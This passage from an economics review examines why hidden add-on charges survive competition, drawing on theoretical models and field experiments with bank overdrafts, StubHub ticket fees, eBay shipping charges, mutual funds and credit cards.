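Heidhues and colleagues also prove a converse. If a product in a market with many firms earns steady profits from hidden charges while a transparent alternative sells at cost, it must be the inferior product. Suppose the transparent contract instead costs $90 to supply, which makes the contract with the surcharge superior. A firm that reveals the surcharge can sell that contract to everyone for slightly under $90 and earn almost $10 per buyer. If 30 percent of buyers are sophisticated, hiding the surcharge earns each firm $11.70 when there are three firms but only $8.75 when there are four, so revealing becomes more profitable once a fourth firm arrives, and hiding ends.

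| Contract with the surcharge | Equal-sized firms | Sophisticated buyers | Profit from hiding | Profit from revealing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $100, no alternative | 2 | None | $25 | $20 | All hide |
| Worth $100, no alternative | 3 | None | $16.70 | $20 | One reveals |
| Worth $100, no alternative | 2 | 30% | $17.50 | $20 | One reveals |
| Worth $75, no alternative | 10 | None | $5 | −$5 | All hide |
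| Worth $100, better alternative | 10 | 30% | $3.50 | −$10 | All hide |
| Worth $100, worse alternative | 4 | 30% | $8.75 | $10 | One reveals |

The converse holds only if revealing the charges is cheap and effective, so an outsider can't always judge a product by whether its sellers explain them. If a campaign cost $2 for every buyer in the market, revealing would earn $8, and four firms would go on hiding the charges on a superior product. Adding a fifth firm would again make revealing more profitable than hiding, but no number of firms would be enough if the campaign cost more than $10 per buyer. Heidhues and colleagues describe free and complete revealing as unrealistically extreme, and say that hiding becomes more likely when revealing costs money or is incomplete.

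### What could hold the headline price up

All of this depends on the floor on the up-front price. One explanation for the floor is that some people want an introductory gift but not the product. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka call them arbitrageurs in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*.

Suppose a bank account costs $100 to run, a naive customer will pay $300 in hidden fees, and opening an account and then avoiding the fees takes $20 worth of trouble. If all customers were naive, banks would compete until each offered a $200 gift for opening an account. But a gift of more than $20 also attracts arbitrageurs, who take the gift and avoid the fees. If only 30 percent of the people who would take the gift are naive, fees would average $90 per account, less than the $100 it costs to run. So banks stop at $20 and earn $180 on each naive customer.

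This kind of floor binds only if the hidden charge exceeds the cost of the product plus the arbitrageur's trouble, and naive customers are few enough that a bank would lose money by accepting everyone. If 60 percent of potential takers were naive, fees would average $180, and competition would push the gift up to $80 and profits down to zero. Heidhues and colleagues compare this with Las Vegas casinos, whose cheap rooms and flights attract both gamblers and people who just want an inexpensive holiday. For ordinary hotels, the hidden charge is too small for the floor to matter, because even at $80 a room attracts only people who want one.

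Even if an account cost the German bank €1,500 a year to run and customers left after one year, the bank would have to give each new customer more than €1,000 to return its profits. Many people would open an account for that money and never use it.

A price floor could also exist because buyers suspect a catch when a price is very low. Heidhues and colleagues suggest this for mortgages, but concede that it is hard to locate the floor without knowing what borrowers believe. They say they don't know whether any floor is binding for printers and hotels.

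### Mutual funds

An actively managed mutual fund pays managers to pick investments, while an index fund tracks a market. Investors may pay a one-off fee on joining, called a front load, and they pay a management fee every year. Heidhues and colleagues treat the front load as the headline price and the management fee as the charge that naive investors overlook.

For mutual funds, the floor on the up-front price comes from the law. The US Investment Company Act of 1940 requires funds to eliminate or reduce any dilution of existing investors' holdings in favour of new investors. Heidhues and colleagues interpret this as ruling out a negative front load, because giving cash to new investors would treat them better than existing ones. They know of no fund that does this. In 2012, share classes that generally had no front load held $6.7 trillion, compared with $1.9 trillion for those with one.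 Even when investors paid a front load, most of it typically went to the broker, so the fund often received nothing up front.

If active funds are worse than index funds after costs, they correspond to the inferior contract in the example. Naive investors choose them because they expect higher returns before fees, or like having a person in charge of their money. Sophisticated investors buy index funds at close to cost, and no fund gains by explaining fees to naive investors, except perhaps an index specialist with a cost advantage, such as Vanguard. This fits a trend that had puzzled economists, since an inferior product would be expected to decline. The number of active funds in the United States rose from 426 in 1975, just before cheap index funds appeared, to 7,223 in 2012.

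High margins on the inferior product also give firms a reason to spend money promoting it, for example by paying brokers to recommend it or advertising it heavily. This spending can use up all the profit from the hidden costs. In line with this, Bergstresser and colleagues (cited by Heidhues and colleagues) found that funds sold through brokers earned lower risk-adjusted returns than funds sold directly.

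Heidhues and colleagues then apply the converse. If active funds were superior, a small one could attract many investors by lowering its fee and explaining why fees matter. Funds don't do this, which Heidhues and colleagues take as further evidence that active funds are inferior. But an experiment they cite offers another explanation. Choi and colleagues asked Wharton business students and Harvard students and staff to choose among funds that tracked the same index, and most failed to minimise fees. If such people overlook fees when nothing else about the funds matters, even a superior small fund might not win many customers by explaining why fees matter.

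### Credit cards

Card issuers can legally pay people to take their cards, but in Heidhues and colleagues' model of this market, the annual fee still has a floor of zero. The annual fee is the headline price, and the hidden charge is the interest that a cardholder will pay because she wrongly expects to clear her balance at once. People can hold several cards, so if an issuer offered $50 to anyone who took its card, many would accept the money and go on using a card they liked better. The issuer would earn nothing from them, because it makes money only when people use its card.

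Most credit cards do have an annual fee of zero. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's report *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), only 16 percent of general-purpose accounts at large banks charged an annual fee in 2024. That year, issuers charged cardholders $160 billion in interest and $31.3 billion in fees. Annual fees, the most visible price, brought in $8.7 billion, less than 5 percent of the total.

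Still, issuers can set prices below zero. Many offer a welcome bonus, and 61.5 percent of offers with a low introductory interest rate also included one. New customers often receive the bonus only after spending a certain amount on the card, which excludes people who would take the money and not use the card. State AG Report, a legal news site, describes complaints about terms that let issuers withdraw a bonus if a customer's behaviour suggests churning, or gaming the offers. Arbitrageurs evidently exist, but issuers have ways to exclude them. The better these work, the more hidden revenue issuers can afford to give back.

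Even so, they don't give all of it back. *Credit Card Banking* (Drechsler, Jung and colleagues, 2026) analysed 550 million accounts covering 90 percent of the US market. After operating expenses, including very large marketing costs, card lending earned 6.8 percent a year on assets, more than four times the average for banks. Much of the gap is compensation for default risk, and about 1.5 percentage points of excess return remained after allowing for it. This fits a floor, but it also fits the paper's own explanation, that issuers use marketing to gain the power to charge more.

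A cap on hidden fees offers a more direct test. If the floor weren't binding in the contract example, reducing the largest surcharge from $70 to $65 would raise the headline price from $10 to $15 and save buyers nothing. With a floor of $60, two firms would keep hiding the surcharge, and the total price would fall from $130 to $125. The US CARD Act of 2009 limited several card fees. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law didn't cover. They found that the limits reduced borrowing costs by 1.6 percent of balances a year, with no sign of an offsetting rise in interest charges. A binding floor would produce this result, but so could other obstacles to raising prices.

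The converse is harder to apply to cards. There are thousands of issuers, so Heidhues and colleagues infer from the issuers' silence that many cardholders would be better off with a debit card. They also argue that unplanned borrowing can't be of much use to borrowers, because otherwise an issuer could win customers by telling them how useful it would be. But issuers do advertise borrowing. A study cited by the CFPB found that mailed card offers put about 90 percent of introductory interest rates on the front page, but less than 10 percent of late fees and penalty rates. Issuers hide the cost of borrowing more than the borrowing itself, which is consistent with deception but doesn't establish that the loans are worthless.

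### Inventing new charges

The floor also affects what firms choose to invent. In *Exploitative Innovation*, Heidhues and colleagues start with a market where the floor isn't binding. A product costs $100 to make and the largest possible surcharge is $50, so competition brings the headline price down to $50. One firm then finds a way to collect $70 in surcharges. Its rivals can copy only half of the idea, so they collect $60 and lower their headline price to $40. The inventor charges slightly less, wins every customer and earns almost $10 on each. It would earn the same amount from an improvement that made its own product worth $20 more to buyers and its rivals' products worth $10 more. In both cases, it would gain nothing if rivals could copy the idea completely.

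A binding floor on the headline price changes this. Suppose one of the two firms in the contract example finds a way to raise the surcharge from $70 to $80, and the other immediately does the same. Neither can lower the headline price, so each now earns $30 per buyer in the market instead of $25.

Suppose instead that one firm makes the contract worth $110 rather than $100, and the other copies the improvement. Neither gains customers or charges more. But revealing the hidden cost would now earn $30, more than the $25 from hiding it, so one of them would reveal it and both would lose their profits. The first firm would therefore pay up to $25 per buyer to prevent the improvement.

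A firm may want its rivals to copy its hidden charges. With three firms and a $70 surcharge, the firms cannot sustain hiding, and none makes a profit. If one firm invents a charge that raises the surcharge to $85 and the others adopt it, each earns about $21.70 by hiding, compared with $20 by revealing. The invention adds only $5 per buyer to what the inventor could collect by hiding, but it makes hiding possible for all three. The inventor benefits from being copied because a rival still limited to $70 would reveal.

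Even improvements that rivals can't copy are more profitable on bad products. Suppose one of two firms makes its contract worth $1 more to buyers. If the contract was originally worth $75, the firm can raise its headline price to $61 and still attract every buyer. Its profit rises from $25 to $51 per buyer, and its rival can't win customers back by revealing the hidden cost, because nobody would buy the contract at its full price. If the contract was originally worth $100, the rival would reveal the hidden cost once it lost its customers. The firm that made the improvement would then earn only its $1 advantage over the rival per buyer, $24 less than before.

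These examples assume that everyone buys exactly one contract, so a better product can't bring new buyers into the market. Heidhues and colleagues also consider demand that grows as the product improves. They find that when rivals can copy both, a small new charge is still more profitable than an equally small improvement, as long as the price floor is below the headline price a monopolist would choose. The charge earns an extra dollar from every existing customer, while the improvement brings in only a few new ones.

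The evidence for all this is suggestive at best. Competitors quickly copied many features of financial contracts that researchers consider deceptive, such as teaser rates and complicated repayment schedules. Card issuers also supply account data to Argus, a service that tells other issuers about current practices, including how they charge fees. Heidhues and colleagues see this as consistent with firms that don't mind being copied, though issuers could have other reasons to share data. The CFPB reports that in 2024 several US issuers told some cardholders they would start charging for paper statements, up to $5.99 each. Any rival could copy such a fee within months. But issuers notified customers of the fee, and printing and mailing a statement costs money, so it is at most a partial example of a hidden charge.

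## When does revealing pay, and does adding competitors help?

A firm gains by revealing hidden costs if it would earn more from informed buyers than from its share of uninformed ones. In the last section's market with two contracts, firms earned nothing from informed buyers because every firm sold the transparent contract at its cost of $70. A firm could profit from informed buyers if it could supply that contract more cheaply than its rivals.

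Suppose its cost is $62. It can charge slightly under $70 and earn almost $8 on everyone who wants the transparent contract. A naive buyer who signs the contract with the surcharge is worth $50, but the firm gets only its share of these buyers. With five equal firms, that share is worth $10 per naive buyer in the market, so the firm keeps the surcharge hidden. With ten, it is worth $5, so the firm reveals the surcharge and sells everyone the transparent contract. Heidhues and colleagues prove more generally that a firm with a cost advantage of M in the better product reveals if M > s(f + a − c), where the right side is its share of the hidden profit.

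A specialist that sells almost only the better product has little hidden profit to lose, so even a small cost advantage gives it a reason to reveal hidden costs. But a small advantage can fund only a small campaign. Heidhues and colleagues think this describes Vanguard, which has explained the benefits of index funds for decades but has thin margins. In 1999 it managed $442 billion and spent $8 million on advertising, less than two cents for every $1,000. The Kaufmann Fund, a hundredth of its size, spent about as much. Vanguard is an imperfect test because its funds own it, so it may care less about profit than the firm in the model.

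A cost advantage can also make revealing profitable when the headline price has no floor. Suppose firm A can supply a product for $70 and collect $20 in hidden charges, while firm B's cost is $80 but it can collect $40. While both firms hide these charges, B can lower its headline price to $40 without losing money and A only to $50, so B wins the market. If A reveals the charges, buyers compare total prices, and A can charge a total just under B's $80 cost and earn almost $10 per buyer. This works only if the product is worth more than $80 to buyers, since otherwise they would not pay that much once they knew the total.

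Firms also have no reason to hide an extra that buyers would be glad to pay for. Suppose the $70 surcharge on the original contract pays for a service worth $75 that buyers don't know about. A buyer who learns about both the surcharge and the service is more willing to sign, so any firm could reveal them, cut its total price by a dollar and take the whole market. In this model, a charge can stay hidden only if it exceeds the value of what it pays for.

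### Revealing to weaken a rival

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, firms choose their prices at the same time as they decide whether to reveal, so rivals can't adjust their prices in response. Dahremöller (2013), in *Unshrouding for Competitive Advantage*, lets firms commit to revealing before they set prices, and lets them differ in how much they earn from the add-on. Hiding then fails to be an equilibrium for almost every combination of parameters, because at least one firm gains by revealing and eliminating its rival's revenue from the hidden add-on.

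In an example with two hotels, a room again costs each hotel $100, 60 percent of guests are naive, and informed guests will pay at most $10 for extras. Hotel A can charge naive guests $30 for extras and hotel B can charge them $20, so hidden extras bring in an average of $18 per guest at A and $12 at B. Each hotel has some loyal guests. If extras brought in the same amount at both, each would earn $10 per guest and serve half the market. In a standard model of two such rivals, each extra dollar a hotel makes from extras relative to its rival raises its profit per guest by a third of a dollar and lowers its rival's by the same amount. A's $6 advantage therefore raises its profit to $12 per guest and lowers B's to $8. A charges $94 for a room and serves 60 percent of guests, while B charges $96 and serves 40 percent.

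Now suppose that before either hotel sets its prices, B announces what extras cost and how to avoid them, and every guest takes notice. Both hotels must then sell extras for $10. B loses $2 of revenue per guest, but A loses $8 and can no longer afford to price its rooms so low. Both hotels now charge $100 for a room, and each earns $10 per guest on half the market. B's profit has risen from $3.20 to $5 per guest in the market. If A had kept its room price at $94, B would have lost the $2 and gained nothing in return.

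Sometimes the hotel that earns more from extras gains by revealing the hidden charge. Suppose hotels A and B can both charge naive guests $20 for extras, which cost A nothing to supply and cost B $5. While the charge is hidden, only naive guests buy extras, so A's advantage averages $3 per guest. Once a hotel reveals the charge, everyone buys extras at $10, and A's advantage grows to $5 per guest.

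If the hotels earned the same from extras before and after, neither would gain by revealing. Dahremöller therefore expects hiding to last where firms earn similar amounts from their add-ons and revealing is expensive. His evidence is anecdotal. Barclays lacked the scale to earn much from actively managed funds, and it advertised their hidden costs and poor performance when it launched its iShares index products. This fits his theory, but it fits Heidhues and colleagues' rule equally well, since a firm with a small share of the hidden profit has little to lose by revealing.

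### Better quality and a limit on hidden charges

Hidden charges can also put a better product at a disadvantage, which gives its seller a reason to reveal them. Inderst and Obradovits (2016), in *Excessive Competition for Headline Prices*, study buyers who choose the offer that seems to give the most quality per dollar. Suppose a good day tour is worth $100 and costs $70 to run, while a poor one is worth $50 and costs $40. If both sell at cost, the good tour gives $1.43 of value per dollar and the poor one $1.25. If both operators can add a hidden fee of $20, competition pushes their headline prices towards $50 and $20. The good tour now seems to give $2 per dollar and the poor one $2.50, so buyers tend to choose the tour that creates less value. The poor tour seems the better deal here whenever the hidden fee exceeds $10.

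An operator with a good tour can remove this handicap by revealing the fees, but then it can't charge them either. Suppose 60 percent of customers compare both tours, and each operator has another 20 percent who see only its own. An operator that reveals a fee of h loses the fee from its own 20 percent, or 0.2 × h per customer in the market. It gains $10 on each customer who compares, or $6 per customer in the market, because the good tour at $80 gives the same value per dollar as the poor one at its cost of $40, and the good tour costs only $70 to run. Revealing therefore pays if the law or something else limits the fee to $30 or less.

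The operators choose which tour to offer before they decide whether to reveal. With a limit below about $23, both would choose the good tour anyway. Between $23 and $30, one of them would be tempted to offer the poor tour, but it knows its rival would respond by revealing the fees. So both offer the good tour, and because neither gains from revealing when the tours are equally good, both keep hiding the fees. An observer would see hidden fees and no attempt to reveal them, although the threat of revealing maintains quality. This makes it harder to infer from firms' silence that a product is inferior, as Heidhues and colleagues do for markets with many firms.

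If the limit is above $30, revealing costs too much and poor tours appear. If only half of customers compared offers, the threat would make no difference at any limit. Inderst and Obradovits conclude that competition and consumer protection each depend on the other. Without a limit, more comparison can make things worse because it passes more of the hidden fee into lower headline prices. Customers who compare tours can then do worse on average than those who see only one.

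### More firms, more messages

The theories disagree about whether adding competitors helps. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, the number of firms makes no difference. In Heidhues and colleagues' example, adding a third firm ended hiding, but no number of firms would have ended it if the contract had been wasteful. Both models assume that one firm's announcement informs as many buyers as ten firms' would.

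*Consumer Myopia, Competition and the Incentives to Unshroud Add-on Information* (Wenzel, 2014) changes this assumption in Gabaix and Laibson's model. Suppose each hotel's announcement informs 30 percent of naive guests, independently of the others. Then 70 percent of naive guests remain naive if one hotel reveals, and 49 percent if two do. Each announcement leaves fewer guests who will pay $20 for extras, which gives the remaining hotels more reason to reveal. With three hotels, it is an equilibrium for all of them to reveal, even if every guest was naive at the start.

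Hiding is also an equilibrium whenever more than half of guests are naive. Wenzel argues that firms will tend to choose the less risky equilibrium, as people often do in coordination experiments. Suppose 60 percent of guests are naive. A hotel that reveals earns a guaranteed $10 per guest on extras. A hotel that hides earns $12 if no rival reveals, $8.40 if one does and $5.88 if two do. With one rival that is equally likely to hide or reveal, hiding earns $10.20 on average, so the hotel hides. With two rivals, if it is equally likely that none, one or both reveal, hiding earns only $8.76 on average, so the hotel reveals. Experimenters can test this prediction by varying the number of sellers in laboratory markets.

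Costly announcements complicate the result because adding firms leaves each one with less profit to pay for them. The table shows the largest share of naive guests at which hotels reveal. The first column of percentages uses the risk argument, and the others show when it is an equilibrium for every hotel to reveal. Each hotel earns $20 per guest divided by the number of hotels, before campaign costs. Those costs are given per guest in the market.

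| Hotels | Free, and less risky than hiding | Free | Campaign costs $0.50 | Campaign costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 71% | 64% | 56% |
| 3 | 68% | 100% | 86% | 67% |
| 4 | 79% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 5 | 90% | 100% | 100% | Never |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | Never | Never |

With a $1 campaign, adding a third hotel makes revealing easier to sustain, adding a fourth makes it slightly harder, and adding a fifth makes it impossible, because each hotel would then earn only $0.80 per guest in the market, less than the campaign costs. If buyers saw no difference between the hotels, even a tiny campaign cost would rule out revealing, as in Heidhues and colleagues' model.

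Adding firms also helps less if their messages crowd each other out. In one variant, the hotels' announcements together reach only 30 percent of naive guests, however many hotels there are. Adding hotels still helps, but if more than 71 percent of guests are naive, the hotels will never all reveal, even when revealing is free.

### Buyers who can't compare whole offers

Wenzel's guests can act on an announcement because it concerns a single charge. A bank may have dozens of charges, and a customer choosing an account doesn't know which ones she will have to pay. *Competition over agents with boundedly rational expectations* (Spiegler, 2006) models a customer who checks one randomly chosen fee at each bank and picks the bank where it is lowest. She then pays that bank's other fees too.

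Suppose no fee can exceed $10, and a bank's two rivals spread their fees evenly between $0 and $10. If the bank charges $5 for every service, it beats both rivals a quarter of the time and earns an average of $1.25 per service for each customer in the market. If it instead makes half its services free and charges $10 for the rest, it wins every customer who happens to check a free one. These uneven fees double its earnings, because it now attracts half of all customers and they still pay an average of $5 per service.

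With two banks, equilibrium fees are spread evenly from $0 to $10. With six, about half of all services are free and the rest cost at least $9. The average is $5 in both cases. Spiegler shows that adding banks never reduces the average, because banks respond to new rivals by spreading their fees further apart. More banks can even leave buyers worse off if banks also choose the quality of each service and each improvement costs more to provide than the last. These results apply only to the parts of the tariff that customers sample at random. Banks would compete fully on anything every customer checks, such as the interest rate on the main account.

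Carlin (2009), in *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, reaches a similar conclusion when firms can choose how complicated to make their prices. Complexity keeps some buyers from finding out which firm is cheapest. When more firms enter, each is less likely to be the cheapest, so it depends more on buyers who can't tell. Prices stay above cost and may rise. But Carlin and Manso (2009), in *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication*, find that competition reduces obfuscation in a model where investors learn over time and firms choose when to confuse them again. Whether competition helps therefore depends on whether buyers' understanding can build up over time, as well as on price complexity.

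### Cheaper search

Competition can also increase when buyers find it easier to visit another seller. *Deception and Competition in Search Markets* (Gamp and Krähmer, 2018) studies a market with many firms, where each visit takes a buyer some time or money. Candid firms sell a superior product, and deceptive firms sell an inferior one that is cheaper to make. Sophisticated buyers can judge quality and whether a product suits them, so they keep looking until they find a suitable product from a candid firm. Naive buyers see only the price and buy from the first firm they visit, because prices are similar everywhere.

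Suppose the superior product costs $100 to make and the inferior one $80, and half of buyers are naive. A deceptive firm sells only to naive buyers but always earns more than $20 on each, because it can charge slightly more than a candid firm. A candid firm sells to both groups but has to compete for sophisticated buyers, who can more readily go elsewhere when searching is easy. Suppose also that a product is worth up to $5 more or less to a buyer depending on how well it suits them, with every amount in that range equally likely. Gamp and Krähmer's equations then imply the following.

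| Cost of visiting a firm | Candid firm's profit per sale | Share of firms that are candid |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $9.72 | 44% |
| $0.10 | $3.87 | 19% |
| $0.01 | $1.68 | 8% |

As search costs approach zero, so does the share of candid firms. The decline isn't always steady. With some other distributions of tastes, a small reduction in search costs can increase the share. The model doesn't vary the number of firms directly, but Gamp and Krähmer suggest that new entrants would lower search costs, because buyers would need less time to find another seller.

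Whether candid firms would reveal the deception depends on how many naive buyers they can inform. A candid firm that could inform every naive buyer in the market would gain, because those buyers would then divide among the candid firms, which make a profit on each sale. When visits cost $0.10, each candid firm would get more than five times as many of these buyers as before. There is no curse of debiasing here, because deceptive firms don't offer informed buyers a bargain as the hotels with hidden extras did.

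But a candid firm that could inform only its own visitors would keep quiet. A naive visitor will buy the product whether or not it suits her. Once informed, she would check first, and might leave to look for a better one.

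## Do buyers really overlook hidden costs?

Models in which hidden costs survive competition mostly depend on naive buyers, but surveys of what buyers know can't establish how common such buyers are. A better test is to change what a seller tells its customers and see how they respond.

### Text messages about overdrafts

Yapi Kredi, one of Turkey's largest banks, agreed to such a test in 2012. An overdraft, which lets a customer spend more than she has in her account, is an add-on to a free account. The bank charged 60 percent a year for it, much more than credit cards typically cost. Its online and cash-machine screens highlighted a single figure for the money available to withdraw, and that figure included the unused overdraft limit. A customer had to click through several more screens or contact the bank to find out the interest rate.

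*Unshrouding* (Alan, Cemalcilar and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment. From September to December, the bank sent randomly assigned text messages to 108,000 account holders who could overdraw but hadn't done so in the previous few months. Half were offered a refund of half their overdraft interest, sometimes with a discount for using a debit card or paying bills automatically. A sixth were reminded that they had an overdraft limit, with no mention of its price. The remaining third received messages only about debit cards or bill payments. About 31 percent of customers overdrew during the experiment.

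| Message | Compared with | Change in share who overdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder of the overdraft limit, no price | Messages that don't mention overdrafts | +0.9 points |
| Half-price overdraft, all versions | Reminder without a price | −1.2 points |
| Half-price overdraft alone | Reminder without a price | −0.7 points (could be chance) |
| Half-price overdraft and bill-payment discount | Reminder without a price | −1.4 points |
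| Half-price overdraft and debit-card discount | Reminder without a price | −1.7 points |

Ordinary demand theory doesn't easily explain these results. If customers' estimates of the overdraft rate had been right on average, they would have learned from the offer only that overdrafts were now cheaper, and they would have overdrawn at least as often. Alan and colleagues conclude that customers had been underestimating the cost. The offer didn't state the 60 percent rate, but it drew attention to the interest, and this seems to have outweighed the discount. The message that didn't mention a price reminded customers only that they could overdraw.

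The 1.2-point fall overstates how much the discount reduced demand, because the comparison group had just read a message that encouraged overdrafts. The table implies a fall of only about 0.3 points compared with customers who read nothing about overdrafts. But halving the price of a loan should have increased borrowing, and it didn't. Customers did respond normally to at least one other offer, since the bill-payment discount raised sign-ups by 0.4 points.

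Customers may also have thought the offer was too good to be true, though Alan and colleagues found no sign that they used the bank's other services less. Distrust would not explain why the plain reminder increased overdrafts, either. The results come from customers who received a message every 10 or 20 days, and a single message had no measurable effect.

Mentioning the price was a poor strategy for the bank, even with existing customers. A rival or regulator that warned people about overdraft fees would have to keep repeating the warning, and the bank could respond with reminders that left out the price. But the experiment doesn't show whether such a warning would lead anyone to choose a different bank, which is the decision most of the theory is about.

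### Fees that appear at the checkout

StubHub, a website for reselling event tickets, adds a fee of about 15 percent to the price of each ticket. From January 2014 the site included this fee in every price it displayed. In August 2015 it randomly chose half of its US visitors and showed them the fee only at checkout, a practice known as drip pricing. Several million people visited the site during the experiment.

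Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, found that visitors who saw the fee late were 14 percent more likely to buy a ticket and spent about 21 percent more overall than visitors who saw the full price from the start. Those who bought also chose better seats and spent 5.4 percent more than buyers in the other group. This higher spending per buyer accounts for at least 28 percent of the extra revenue.

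The fee surprised people. Visitors who hadn't yet seen it were 19 percent more likely to select a ticket than those who had, but 45 percent less likely to complete the purchase once it appeared. Still, the extra visitors who reached the checkout more than made up for those who left, and fewer than a quarter went back to look for something cheaper. Blake and colleagues suggest some buyers were reluctant to give up a ticket they had already chosen, or didn't want to search again.

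An earlier experiment at StubHub gave a similar result. In 2012 the site showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches, and visitors were about 12 percent less likely to buy tickets to those matches. This estimate is less certain because the experiment covered few matches, and some fans may have switched to matches that only looked cheaper.

StubHub had shown buyers the full price upfront, while Ticketmaster and other sites added their fees late in the purchase. On September 1, 2015, StubHub went back to adding its fees late for all buyers.

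Hiding a surcharge doesn't always increase sales. Blake and colleagues contrast their results with those of Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter, who studied more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema. When the cinema hid its surcharge for 3D films until the checkout, more customers began a purchase, but more also abandoned it, and the cinema sold no more tickets than when it showed the surcharge at the start. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues thought that hiding charges might not work online because leaving a purchase takes one click. But leaving is just as easy on StubHub. One difference is that a cinema customer who learns about the surcharge only has to decide whether to see the film, while a StubHub customer may have to compare hundreds of seats again.

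### Shipping charges

Online auctions allow a simple test. A bidder who would pay $20 in total for a CD should bid up to $16 if shipping costs $4 and up to $20 if shipping is free, so the split between price and shipping shouldn't affect the seller's total revenue. In *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, Hossain and Morgan auctioned 40 music CDs and 40 Xbox games, varying the opening bid and the shipping charge but holding their sum fixed. Morgan and Hossain (2006) report in *plus shipping and handling* that a low opening bid with a high shipping charge attracted more bidders and raised more revenue, but only if the shipping charge wasn't excessive.

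Brown, Hossain and Morgan's *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression* (2010) also varied whether bidders could easily see the shipping charge. Sellers earned more by raising the charge when it was hidden and by disclosing it when it was low. Neither result came from a change in the number of bidders.

The gain from disclosing a low shipping charge suggests that bidders weren't completely naive. If they had ignored shipping, disclosing even a small charge would have lowered their bids. They must have been allowing for some hidden charge, and bid more when they learned it was small. But raising a hidden charge would also increase a seller's revenue if bidders were rational and simply didn't check, since they would all bid as if the charge were typical. If bidders made a mistake, it was to assume a typical charge when a seller didn't disclose one, because the sellers who charged the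 most had the most reason not to disclose it.

An earlier version by Hossain and Morgan (2006) covers eBay's change to displaying shipping charges prominently. After the change, sellers no longer made more money by shifting part of the price into shipping, but their average revenue seems to have risen. So although each seller could gain by raising a hidden charge, hiding charges may not have benefited sellers as a group, possibly because bidders had been protecting themselves by bidding less for everything.

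Most eBay sales now have fixed prices. Tran (2019), in *Partitioned Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, reconstructed the offers available to buyers of several products, including video games, on eBay's German site. For most products, buyers behaved as if they ignored 40 to 100 percent of the shipping fee, although for some they took it fully into account. Only half of the estimates held up under different assumptions. Buyers lost at most about 5 percent of what they gained from their purchases. eBay capped shipping fees at €9.50, and buyers' preference for free shipping partly offset their neglect of the fees. Large mistakes about a small charge may therefore do little harm, which leaves buyers little reason to correct them.

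### Unread terms and undisclosed facts

Shoppers could protect themselves by reading the terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. The rest aren't necessarily naive, because a shopper who assumes the terms are bad has no need to read them. But a seller that improved its terms would win very few extra customers unless it advertised the improvement.

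The unravelling argument requires people to distrust silence, which laboratory experiments can test directly. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin had one participant, the sender, decide whether to disclose a private fact to another, the receiver. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who said nothing, at least without repeated feedback. Senders disclosed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones, and senders who expected less suspicion withheld more. Senders' expectations were accurate on average.

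A little misplaced trust can stop unravelling before it is complete. Suppose a sender knows a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and earns more if the receiver guesses higher. If receivers were fully sceptical, they would guess 1 whenever a sender was silent, and only senders with a 1 would have nothing to gain by speaking. If receivers guess 2.2 instead, senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, while the rest still reveal their numbers. The average hidden number is then 1.5, so receivers overestimate it by 0.7.

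Real buyers could well be less sceptical than these receivers, who at least knew that someone had withheld a fact from them.

### A rival explanation without naive buyers

Glenn Ellison's *A Model of Add-On Pricing* (2005) offers a different explanation for expensive add-ons. Buyers can't easily see an add-on's price before they choose a seller, but they correctly expect it to be high. Sellers profit because customers who want the add-on also tend to care less about price. *Nested search* (2026) groups this model with theories in which hidden fees arise even though buyers are fully rational, because finding out prices takes time or money.

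Suppose two hotels each spend $100 to supply a room and nothing to supply extras. Half of the guests are business travellers, who would pay $20 for the extras, and half are bargain hunters, who would pay only $5. A hotel gains nothing from a low price that guests can't see, so both charge $20 for extras, and only business travellers buy them. If one hotel cuts its room price by a dollar, it wins 7.5 percent of all bargain hunters from the other hotel, but only 2.5 percent of all business travellers.

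Extras bring in an average of $10 per guest. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, competition would return all of this to guests through cheaper rooms. Here, three-quarters of the guests a hotel attracts by cutting its room price are bargain hunters, who don't buy extras. Each new guest therefore brings in an average of only $5 from extras, so competition lowers the room price by only $5, from $110 to $105. Hotels make a profit of $15 per guest, compared with $10 if there were no extras.

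If both hotels displayed the price of extras, they would compete on that price too, and profit would fall to about $13.30 per guest. If only one hotel displayed the price and lowered it slightly, it would gain only about 10 cents for every guest in the market, so even a small advertising cost would deter it. Hotels can therefore charge high add-on prices without displaying them, and earn lasting profits, without a price floor and without misleading anyone.

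Both theories can therefore explain a low headline price and an expensive extra that sellers don't advertise. The Turkish experiment helps separate them. Rational customers who don't look up a price because it takes too much effort may guess wrongly, but their guesses should be right on average, so a discount shouldn't make them borrow less. Alan and colleagues point out that the effort of searching could explain their results only if customers consistently underestimated the cost and quickly forgot what they learned, and that such customers would hardly be rational.

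Compulsory charges provide another test. In Ellison's model, hotels profit by sorting guests into those who buy extras and those who don't, and a fee that everyone pays can't sort them. *Shrouded Information and Strategic Transparency* (Chiles, 2017) compared compulsory resort fees at US hotels with fees for wireless internet, which guests could decline. Hotels were one to two percentage points more likely to charge a resort fee for every ten additional hotels in their market, and were also more likely to charge one if their competitors did. To allow for local conditions that might affect all hotels in a market, Chiles used how often the competitors' chains charged resort fees elsewhere.

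Internet fees didn't follow this pattern. Many of the factors that theory links to hiding fees were unrelated or negatively related to them. Chiles concludes that charges like these may often be ordinary price discrimination, or charging more to customers who are willing to pay more. That conclusion fits poorly with Gabaix and Laibson's best-known example, a hotel with optional extras. Their account of hidden surcharges may describe real hotels better than their account of avoidable add-ons.

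The explanations are harder to separate at StubHub. The fee is compulsory and roughly the same percentage for every ticket, so a rational buyer could learn it once and add it to each price. But hiding it also makes comparison slower. Visitors who saw the fee late were twice as likely to open three or more listings, perhaps because checking each total at the checkout was easier than calculating it. Hiding a fee can therefore affect even buyers who know about it.

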